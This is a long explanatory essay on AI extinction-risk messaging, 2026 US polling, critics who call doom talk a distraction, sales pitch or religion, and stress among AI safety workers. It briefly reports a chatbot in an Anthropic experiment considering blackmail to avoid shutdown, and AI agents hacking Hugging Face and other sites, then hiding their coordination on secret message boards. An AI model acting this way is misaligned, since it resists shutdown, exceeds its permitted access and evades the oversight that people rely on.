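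A later American experiment found more support for using fear. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 methods on 7,624 adults. In four of them, people imagined and wrote about a future in which they or a fictional character either suffered from a failure to deal with climate change or benefited from dealing with it. Imagining themselves in the bad future increased their intentions to act the most, and also made them angrier and more afraid. Imagining the good future did not significantly increase their intentions, which agrees with Oettingen and Schwörer's finding that pleasant fantasies alone don't make people work harder.

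The bad future in the exercise was preventable, so the exercise gave people a reason to act as well as a threat. Having people write a letter to a child they were close to worked almost as well, and made them feel anger, hope and determination together. Fear and hope are compatible, and a message about AI could include both a child's future and the danger to it.

Sinclair and colleagues also found that telling people how much different actions reduce emissions convinced them that the actions mattered, but did not strengthen their intention to act. The exercise about a bad future strengthened intentions without convincing people that the actions mattered. These results complicate Witte's theory, because persuading people that an action would work may not be enough, and may not always be necessary. Unlike the tree-planting task, though, this experiment recorded what people said they would do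 rather than what they did.

A message can change sharing, belief or effort without changing the others. This probably applies to AI too, since it concerns how people respond to surveys and requests rather than anything special about the climate. The ranking of messages is less likely to apply. Participants in the global experiment already believed strongly in climate change, averaging about 86 out of 100, and they could help by eating less meat or planting a tree. Many people are still forming their opinions about AI, so messages might change their views more. But they can do little about superintelligence on their own, which makes it harder to turn concern into action.

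### Reaching the public through online video

In 2026, campaigners put more effort into reaching people who don't read research papers or attend book talks. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described a gathering in Berkeley at the end of the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for about a dozen video makers. The fellows had to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society, such as workplace automation or catastrophe.

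One reason for the change is that established video makers already have an audience. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that the group sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on such work.

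Ladish, who in 2022 had urged people to pursue whatever chances of survival remained, now runs Palisade Research and spoke at the gathering. Talking to strangers in bars and taxis had taught him to avoid technical terms. When he told them "I think we might all die", they usually wanted to hear more. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that a subject can interest people in conversation even if messages about it test badly.

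Drew Spartz, whose channel *Species* has more than 300,000 subscribers, said that few people at first watched his video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. After he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, the video reached 10 million views.

That is one video, and YouTube might have begun recommending it for other reasons. If the new title did cause the rise, it shows that alarm attracts attention, which Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure. It doesn't show that viewers believed the warning or acted on it. Campaigners who choose titles by view counts will tend to choose the most alarming ones, even if a calmer title would persuade more of the people who watch.

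Some of the videos avoid this problem by focusing on ordinary life. Janet Oganah, a fellow who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, discusses AI mainly in relation to work. Campaigners who hire independent presenters also don't control everything the presenters say. Hank Green, who hosted the paid *SciShow* episode, said he leaned towards thinking it was silly to believe AI would kill people, though he took the opposing view seriously.

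### American opinion in September 2026

The warnings by Coxon and others in September 2026 reached a public that was already unhappy about AI. Gallup (2026) had found that attitudes were becoming less favorable, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that half of Americans were worried about AI in August, and that the share who felt angry about it had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%. People who used it every day were almost as likely to be worried as everyone else.

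Several polls followed the warnings. In one, Public First questioned 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. About half thought AI leaders who warn of this believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

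Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. A campaigner who talks only about AI escaping control therefore leaves out what most people fear more, even though a large majority fears both to some degree.

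These figures can't be compared with Jain's 27% to measure the warnings' effect. Voters in June said whether extinction was likely, whereas respondents in September answered questions about a level of risk or how concerned they were. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could be very concerned and still answer that extinction is unlikely. Quinnipiac did repeat one question from March, about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The result had hardly changed, with 53% now expecting more harm. That question didn't cover extinction, so fear of it may still have grown.

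Answers about policy depended on the options each poll offered. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development because AI was already "good enough", and 31% wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slower development to a halt. Many people who choose a pause over continuing may therefore prefer a slowdown when a poll includes that option.

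In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. They included many people who were not very concerned about human survival, so advocates don't need to convince everyone of the danger before asking for a law requiring such standards.

Political division may be a greater obstacle than disbelief. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap between parties: 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

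The polls don't show what caused the gap. Liberals may have responded more to the warnings, or conservatives may have followed Trump in dismissing them. The Politico poll found a smaller difference, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk, so concern is still common on both sides. Campaigners for an international treaty have a particular reason to keep it that way, because the Senate can approve a treaty only with a two-thirds majority, which neither party is likely to have alone.

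## Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction, a sales pitch or a religion

In the September 2026 poll for Politico, 26% of Americans thought AI leaders' warnings about extinction were marketing. Many journalists and academics suspect the same. Some also say the warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing, or that belief in AI doom is a religion presented as science. One article may make all three charges, but each needs different evidence. A true warning could still distract people from present harms such as discrimination, and a company could profit from a warning it sincerely believed.

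### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) describes talk of existential risk as "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard wrote it after Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk called for slower AI development in September. She argued that people across the political spectrum had begun to resist those harms, for instance by opposing data centres and banning AI from classrooms, and that the warnings then gave everyone something else to discuss. Her argument doesn't depend on the executives lying, because their warnings could shift attention whatever they believe.

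Lennard found the timing of the warnings suspicious, but they also followed the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation, which explain the timing at least as well.

The complaint is older than these events, and people with quite different politics make it. In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, Hanna and Bender wanted policy to focus on preventing the harm AI does to people now. In November 2026, Mills reported in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, shared this worry.

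The charge of distraction is right only if extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms rather than from other subjects. Suppose a parliament holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. If it holds 16 after a wave of warnings, eight of them about extinction, that leaves eight about present harms, two fewer than before. If it holds 20, with the same eight about extinction, 12 are about present harms, two more than before. The number of hearings on extinction is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether present harms have lost attention.

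*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people that tested whether talk of extinction is a distraction. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about immediate harms, such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

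The table shows the average effect of the extinction headlines. The first column of results comes from the first or second experiment, depending on which included the question, and the second column comes from the third experiment, which repeated it.

| What people rated | First result | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
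| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about extinction but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, only the two results in the first row and the +0.18 remained statistically significant. The −0.42 narrowly missed significance. It might reflect a real contrast, since losing a job can seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the effect disappeared in the larger third experiment, which had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement instead of one.

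In the third experiment, people also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias or lost jobs. Hoes made a more careful claim than the one in the paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

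The experiments can't show what happens when newspapers run such headlines for months in place of other stories, because the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't measure what foundations fund or how lawmakers spend their time, which matter more to critics like Lennard. A foundation with a fixed budget for AI has to take money from one project to give it to another, even if its staff care about both.

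The political record is mixed on whether talk of extinction distracts from other harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came five months after the Statement on AI Risk, and it covered discrimination, fraud and privacy as well as the most dangerous models. A few days later, the British government held an international summit that focused on extreme risks. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, told Scientific American that the different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful". The executive order fits her view better than the summit does.

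The philosopher Huw Price thinks people should not have to choose between discussing AI's present harms and discussing a possible catastrophe. In 2023, the journal *Nature* urged its readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. In reply, *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill eight billion, Price suggests a limit no higher than the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at about one in 10 million flights.

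On this view, people who want to set the risk aside must be almost certain that it is negligible, whereas people who want it investigated need only show that it is plausible. This is a strong argument against dropping the subject, but it doesn't settle how a foundation should divide its money, which also depends on what each project would achieve. A million dollars might do more good spent on reducing bias in hiring software if nobody has a promising way to spend it on preventing extinction.

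### Whether the warnings are advertising

Warning that AI could kill everyone may help to sell it, because a machine that could do so would have to be powerful, and investors and customers want powerful technology. Serazio (2026) writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." Serazio also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering enormous stock market listings. The historian Lee Vinsel calls criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it "criti-hype".

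Serazio thinks a warning can be an advertisement even if the danger is real and the speaker means it. But his own research on more than 70 AI commercials gives this idea little support. He found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, so companies seem to sell convenience in their paid advertising. Lennard also notes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. Share prices can fall for many reasons, but a successful advertisement should raise them.

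Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, likewise accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger were sincere. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Ball still thinks that such alarm can become "a kind of salesmanship", and that Hubinger seems to have had no basis for his number. Price replies to this kind of objection that people managing new risks always have to rely on rough expert judgements. That justifies using such numbers, but Hubinger's is still no more reliable than his judgement.

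Ball is more persuasive about who gets the blame. News reports said OpenAI's model had "gone rogue" when it attacked Hugging Face. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The operators could have switched it off if they had been watching. Describing AI agents as if they were a virus makes it easy to overlook the company's decisions. People who fear extinction also have reason to object to this language, since they want companies to be more careful or to stop.

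In a second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its staff as geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand. The industry may have made talk of extinction more popular, but it did not invent it. Ball himself mentions earlier warnings by Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom sold AI. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) notes that OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of AI in 2015, when it had no product to advertise.

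Warnings might also help companies shape the law. The Nation has accused Altman of threatening to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over regulation while proposing rules that would let only companies rich enough to invest in safety develop AI. Such rules would make it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf makes the most careful version of this argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believes that Amodei means what he says, but thinks Amodei's worry comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic is still preparing to go public. Karpf calls Amodei's three steps for slowing AI down potentially good ideas that all happen to benefit Anthropic, and predicts that the company will revise them if they get in its way.

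One of Amodei's steps is to have independent evaluators work inside AI companies, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He says that if they earn a fifth of what the company's engineers earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn as much, the money will come from the company's investors. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

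These are good reasons for governments to appoint and pay the evaluators, whether or not AI could cause extinction. Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because in June Amodei had proposed letting governments block unsafe models. Rules modelled on Anthropic's practices would still burden its competitors more than Anthropic, so its support for them is weaker evidence of sincerity than support for rules that would hurt Anthropic most.

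The sales pitch theory can't explain everyone who warns of extinction. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and Coxon left Anthropic. Stuart Russell is a professor at Berkeley, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut down the industry they would supposedly be promoting. These people can gain attention, donations or book sales from their warnings, but they don't profit when a company buys more AI.

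Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses Coxon's fear that humanity might not survive the decade. But he still values Coxon's account of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, because Coxon worked there for about three years.

A speaker's motive should affect how much weight a warning gets, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a listener puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and thinks an AI company would issue a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% if it weren't, because warnings help sales. Hearing the company's warning should raise the estimate only to about 6.6%. Now suppose the warning comes instead from an employee with a career to lose, who would speak out 40% of the time if the danger were real and 5% if it weren't. That warning should raise the estimate from 5% to about 30%.

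Both increases are too large in practice. They assume that speakers can tell whether the danger is real, and insiders who share the same ideas aren't independent witnesses. But if a company would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, its warning leaves the listener's estimate at 5%. Exposing the company's motive therefore removes its warning as evidence for the danger, but isn't evidence against the danger.

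Critics need an argument about AI itself to show that the danger is imaginary. Richard Seymour offers one in Jacobin, where he writes that a language model is a fixed function with no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that people who predict a takeover mistake a description of the model's behaviour for its cause.

Yet a model that reliably behaves as if it had a goal could do damage whether or not it wants anything, just as a thermostat heats a house without wanting to. Seymour accepts that attributing goals to models predicts their behaviour well in the situations researchers have tested. So he and the people he criticises disagree mainly about whether much more capable systems would pursue goals as persistently in new situations, and neither side can yet prove its view.

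### Whether belief in AI doom is a religion

Lennard finds "theological overtones" in the idea that humanity is approaching a threshold that leads to either destruction or salvation. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, interprets Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 as a vision of paradise rather than an economic forecast. Even Amodei has complained of "quasi-religious" thinking about AI risk.

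People who predict the end of the world have a poor record. In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, Robbins (2026) recalls that in 1014, after years of Viking attacks, the Archbishop of York told his listeners that the world was nearing its end. That record is a good reason to distrust people whose only evidence is that the times feel terrible. But nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so anyone looking back will see only failed ones. Those failures could not have shown in 1945 that nuclear weapons were safe.

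Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for the unstated assumptions behind such predictions in academic work. In September 2024, they searched two large databases and found 233 papers on AI and existential risk. They removed duplicates and papers that barely discussed the subject, and at least two of the researchers read each of the remaining 81. They concluded that the literature contains bold predictions, questionable calculations and an "at times, quasi-messianic" conviction that AI will surpass humans.

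Bareis and his colleagues found that many papers move from present-day AI to artificial general intelligence without clearly defining the latter. A considerable share connect loss of human control with consciousness or self-awareness, and some assume these will appear once computers become powerful enough. Papers often give probabilities or dates, which the researchers think makes the writers look like experts on the future. Almost none discuss the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI development depends on.

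Some of these criticisms have little bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The assumption about consciousness matters little, because the argument from instrumental convergence applies equally to a system that feels nothing. A precise-looking number may lead readers to trust it too much, but removing it wouldn't change the risk.

Leaving out chips and money is more serious. In one of the few sceptical papers in the review, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that resources and the laws of physics will eventually limit improvements in AI, and that research becomes less productive over time. If progress stopped well short of superintelligence, the main argument for extinction risk would fail. But by September 2026, Amodei was reporting that progress had sped up because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Thorstad could still be right that there is a limit, but it would make humanity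 safer only if AI reached it before becoming dangerous.

The review can't show how common these faults are in the best work on the subject. Bareis and colleagues mostly refer to "many" or "some" papers without counting them. They excluded books and blogs, where much of the debate takes place, and admit that critics seem to publish outside the databases used for the review. They also say JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. That claim is hard to reconcile with Vance's complaint that regulation would protect large companies from competition.

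Unstated assumptions are common on every side. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, 76% of conclusions about AI's risks depended on at least one premise the speaker left out. Pessimists gave slightly more premises than optimists, an average of 5.85 against 5.47. After the researchers controlled for topic, both sides relied on a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causes and values.

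An unstated premise can also be true. Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can keep a superintelligence safe forever partly assumes that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. He never said so on the podcast, but few programmers would disagree. Readers therefore have to find the missing premise and check it. Bareis and his colleagues offer useful questions for this, such as what would count as proof that someone had built artificial general intelligence.

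The comparison with religion is damaging if people who warn of extinction refuse to say what would change their minds, or treat every event as confirmation, because their confidence would then be worthless as evidence. A group can use apocalyptic language, hold midwinter gatherings and admire its founders and still be right about chemistry or the climate. But these features are a reason for outsiders to give the group's agreement less weight, since members may have learned their estimates from one another.

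### A reply from the left

Lennard and Seymour write for left-wing publications, but the left is divided. On the day Lennard's article appeared, Futrelle (2026) told readers of *The Nation* to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively" in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. He compared the summer's incidents to cockroaches, because seeing one usually means there are many more. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reported that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta reported one case. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had also attacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a store of code that programmers use worldwide.

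An independent investigation found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. They had planned it, and then tried to cover it up, on secret message boards they had built. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." She feared a later swarm would hide its activity better, so people might not get such a clear warning again.

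These events weaken the distinction between speculative dangers and present harms, on which the charge of distraction depends. Loss of control over AI was once purely speculative, but it is now also a present harm with identifiable victims. The events also partly answer the charge that talk of extinction is a religion, because outsiders can read the agents' messages and check what happened.

They don't show that extinction is likely. Futrelle says the agents displayed no superhuman intelligence, and Mitchell's point about the missing safeguards still applies. Cotra's "50%" was an impression, and the remaining half could be much harder, because a takeover would require AI systems to withstand people trying to stop them.

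Senator Bernie Sanders also takes the danger seriously. According to Ball, he told the BBC that people would have to be "morons" not to listen when the experts themselves are warning them. On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Nathalie Maréchal had already described Sanders's "descent into doomerism", and Emily Bender, one of the hosts, called it "absolutely dreadful".

Sanders is too quick to defer to experts, who disagree with one another, but he and his critics want some of the same laws. Karpf would like the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, to hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause. People could support that whether they see the attack on Hugging Face as ordinary corporate negligence or as a rehearsal for a takeover.

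## How framings affect the people who work on the problem

People who work on AI safety hear far more talk of catastrophe than voters do, and they react to it in different ways. In 2022, Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post prompted one reader to try to solve alignment. But in the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish mentioned a leading researcher who found Yudkowsky's pessimism demotivating.

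Both reports can be true. Suppose such talk brings 30 new people into the field and makes 500 existing researchers 5% less productive. The field gains 30 people and loses the work of 25. If productivity falls by 10% instead, it loses the work of 50. Nobody knows the real figures, and an anecdote can show that an effect exists but not how common it is.

It is also hard to tell why people decided to enter or leave the field. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, posted on LessWrong in April 2022, noted that people were deciding to enter alignment research. But AI labs had published impressive results in the same two weeks as Yudkowsky's post, so some newcomers may have been responding to those. Forum comments also miss many people who gave up, since someone who has left the field has little reason to return to say so.

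Others were undecided. One long-time reader commented on the guide that the forum had led them to conclude they should quit their job and borrow money for a degree in machine learning, but that they couldn't judge whether this was right. People replied that grants could pay for retraining and that plenty of useful jobs didn't need the degree. Someone else recommended quitting and enjoying the sunshine. The guide advised against rash action, because even those who expected AGI soonest thought it was years away.

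### A survey of burnout and stress

The psychology writer Spencer Greenberg, who founded the website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar problems. He presented the results in 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

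| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome, a secret fear of not being good enough | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry about the work | 54% |
| Problems that at least moderately reduced their effectiveness | 52% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

Very few respondents seemed to have an anxiety or depressive disorder. The typical respondent had trouble switching off from work, which was much more common than hopelessness or depression (29%) or fear of death (22%).

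The true rates could be quite different. Clearer Thinking invited people to take an anonymous survey about the psychological challenges of their work, which probably appealed most to those who had some. If people who had considered cutting back or leaving were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up only about 21% of the field. Even with a random sample of 80 people, the 45% could be off by about 11 percentage points. But exhausted people may have ignored the invitation, which would make the figures too low.

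MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, reports that about 80% of its alumni still work in AI safety. The rest may have left because of stress, a better offer or a lack of jobs. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* describes a man who applies to several organisations, all of which reject him, and takes a job outside AI safety to pay his bills. He is demotivated, but a more hopeful message about AI would not have got him hired.

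*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) describes a case of burnout that its writer saw during a summer at Constellation, a San Francisco Bay Area workspace shared by many AI safety organisations. One person in the same residency arrived with good connections and plans for a major life change, burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career. Long hours didn't seem to be the whole explanation. This person already found it hard to separate work from private life, and people in that community discussed AI safety at lunch, at home with housemates and at evening events.

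A senior programme manager suggested that burnout can be common even among people who don't work the longest hours. People who think their work might help prevent extinction can always find a reason to do a little more, which would explain why some feel guilty and have trouble switching off. But the manager acknowledged that other high-pressure fields may have many of the same problems, and people can have imposter syndrome without believing in doom.

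In Greenberg's survey, people described what they struggled with and what helped. The survey didn't compare people who think about dignity with people who look for outs or picture a good future, so it can't show whether any of these framings leads to burnout. A training programme could test this by randomly assigning newcomers different introductory readings and checking a year later who still worked in the field and how they felt.

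### Whether to keep the danger in mind

Until someone does such a study, people have to choose between different pieces of personal advice. The advice differs most on how much to think about the danger.

A longer guide by the same writer, *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, followed the quick guide in April 2025. The writer thought humanity's chance of survival might be 3% or 5%, and compared living with those odds to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that everyone else has the illness too. The guide recommends continuing to pursue what one values, by enjoying some of it now and working to make more of it possible later.

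The guide also tells readers not to avoid thinking about the danger. The writer argues that a person who believes in the danger but never thinks about it is hardly better off than one who doesn't believe in it. The writer thinks most people give the danger far too little attention, and would rather give it too much, even if that hurts.

That will cause a lot of unpleasant feelings, so the guide uses ideas from acceptance and commitment therapy to explain how to live with them. It says people can tolerate almost any emotion and that fighting one usually makes it worse. People can also feel more than one emotion at a time, so they can enjoy a good meal while grieving for the world. The guide recommends accepting the grief without accepting the situation that causes it.

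Sarah, who writes the blog Longer Ramblings, prefers to forget the danger outside work. She describes a Fast World, where AI will transform everything within a few years, and a Slow World, where life continues at its usual pace. She thinks people trying to reduce the risk should work in the Fast World but live in the Slow one. When a friend gets engaged, she wants to look forward to the friend's decades of marriage, which she sees as part of being happy for someone. She also fears that people who live in the Fast World will come to pity everyone with a five-year plan, and points out that those living in the Fast World might be wrong about AI.

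Sarah and the guide agree more than they seem to, since the guide doesn't ask anyone to think about extinction all the time and Sarah doesn't want researchers to forget it at work. But Sarah admits that the Slow World is a form of denial and says she wants to delude herself "as thoroughly as I can", while the guide rejects any comfort that depends on a false belief.

The guide's position is stronger, because people can't easily limit a false belief to their time off. Someone who spends every weekend convinced that there is plenty of time may also put off an urgent project on Monday. Sarah could get most of what she wants just by imagining it. People cry over characters in novels without believing they exist, and she can picture her friend's golden wedding anniversary without deciding how likely it is.

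Greenberg recommends a kind of acceptance that makes it possible to be calm and still work hard. As Rodriguez (2026) summarises it in notes on the podcast, which she hosted, people should stop rebelling mentally against reality so that they can act. His example is a patient with a probably fatal illness who accepts the odds and does everything possible to improve them. Other people in the field point to survival video games, in which the player always loses eventually but still tries hard and has fun. (Most players can start again, of course.)

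Some people who seek peace also try to give up hope, so that they no longer crave a good outcome. Ladish, however, found hope motivating. Greenberg favors hope because he thinks it is overconfident to be certain of doom, and that people who aren't certain still have something to work for.

Journalists often ask Yudkowsky how he is coping with the end of the world, and he gave three answers in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025). As a fiction writer, he thinks a character who goes mad when the apocalypse approaches is a cliché, and he doesn't want to be one. He also remembers that the end of the world isn't about him, so his feelings about it don't deserve to be the centre of the story. Finally, he simply decides to stay sane.

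He explains the third method by describing how he sometimes gets out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few seconds, then lets the picture turn into movement. He says the picture feels like a prediction but works as a plan, so he isn't lying to himself about how likely he is to get up. He also thinks people do some foolish things partly because they expected to, so he avoids picturing himself breaking down. Amodei said something similar about belief in doom, but the idea is more plausible here, since people have far more control over their own behaviour than over the fate of humanity.

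Yudkowsky expected almost nobody to be able to copy him, and he noted that medication may work better than clear thinking for someone with a brain chemistry problem. But Raymond Arnold, who had asked him to write the post, found it helpful to realise that he could choose to be less melodramatic. Another reader thought the harder problem was knowing what to do. People who have always wanted to leave a mark on the world need a new purpose if the world may not survive. One reply offered a minimum standard rather than a purpose: staying still and dying quietly would already be better than going crazy, and people could switch to a better plan when they thought of one.

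Yudkowsky and the slow guide both encourage people to face the danger, but the guide makes room for grief, while Yudkowsky spends little time on his own. His approach could make distressed readers think they are being self-centred, and so keep them from asking for help. He tries to prevent this by explaining that when he calls sanity a skill, he means that people may be able to learn it, and that nobody should feel bad for not having learned it yet.

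Greenberg suggests that people who think they ought to be terrified imagine a dial that controls how much fear they feel. Rodriguez had thought intense fear was the correct response to a huge problem, but realised she would turn the dial most of the way down. Greenberg argues that fear prepares the body for a short burst of drastic action, and that staying in that state for years damages health and judgement.

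Depression and despair can also distort a person's estimate of the risk, just as Schopenhauer thought hope distorted judgement. The slow guide warns that depression makes every forecast gloomier, and that certainty of doom can be easier to bear than uncertainty, because someone with no hope left has less to fear from bad news.

### Children, savings and rest

Rodriguez told Greenberg that some people who work on existential risk delay having children or decide against it because the next few years may be the most important of their careers. One parent, who wrote the slow guide, feared that their daughter might not live to be a teenager. The writer's wife wrote the girl a letter saying that they couldn't promise her a good world but hoped to give her a good childhood.

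Decisions about having children depend on values as well as forecasts. A couple who think a short life can be well worth living have less reason to wait than a couple who would want a child only if they could expect her to grow up. Waiting also carries a risk if AGI arrives later than expected, since some people who put off having children for ten years will find that they no longer can.

Sarah warns that people who expect the world to end soon may spend money they later wish they had kept. Even a high estimate of the risk doesn't justify spending everything. Suppose someone is dividing their money between this decade and the next, and each doubling of what they spend in a decade improves that decade by the same amount. Ignoring interest, they should split the money evenly if they are sure to need it in both. If they think they have a 50% chance of being alive and still needing money in the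 next decade, they should save a third of the money. If they think the chance is 10%, they should still save about 9%.

Greenberg compares people who never rest to a runner who sprints the whole race. Olympic athletes rest because it helps them win, and he thinks rest also helps people who care only about reducing the risk. He also thinks some people overwork because they want others to admire them. Rodriguez recognised this motive in herself, although she had always told herself that she worked hard to do more good.

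How well the comparison fits depends on how much time is left before AGI. Someone who works 60 hours a week and burns out after two years works fewer hours in total than someone who works 45 hours a week for three. But if AGI arrives after two years, the first person will have worked a third more. People who expect AGI very soon therefore have a reason to work long hours if the extra hours are productive, which Greenberg doubts. They also have to be right about the date, because someone who works at that pace for two years and then learns that AGI is still five years away may be too exhausted to contribute in the years that matter most.

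The slow guide suggests working hardest when effort is clearly making a difference, and keeping more time for ordinary life when the odds of survival are so low that effort barely changes them. Yudkowsky slowed down for the same reason. But early gains make later ones possible, so if everyone in the field waited for better odds, those odds might never come.

Guilt can also keep people working. Greenberg calls it "dirty fuel", a phrase he takes from Stephen Zerfas, because it often gets results but can wear people out. He doesn't advise giving it up all at once, since many people have never relied on anything else. They can first try other motives, such as working with a friend or promising themselves a reward, on small tasks. He also advises people who relax by scrolling through alarming AI news to do something more restful instead, like walking the dog. Switching to more work would leave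 them just as tired.

Some survey respondents said starting concrete work had made them less anxious. The work may have calmed them, but people may also find it easier to start once they feel less anxious.

### Why Coxon left and Hubinger stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, aged 27. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought neither company was acting responsibly. He believed that OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they thought no rival would be as careful.

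Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call this work fake. Coxon also thought private companies shouldn't decide on their own to build such systems, and he said he was leaving the industry altogether. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

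Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger in the reply where he gave his estimate of above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and, like Hubinger, kept his job, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried.

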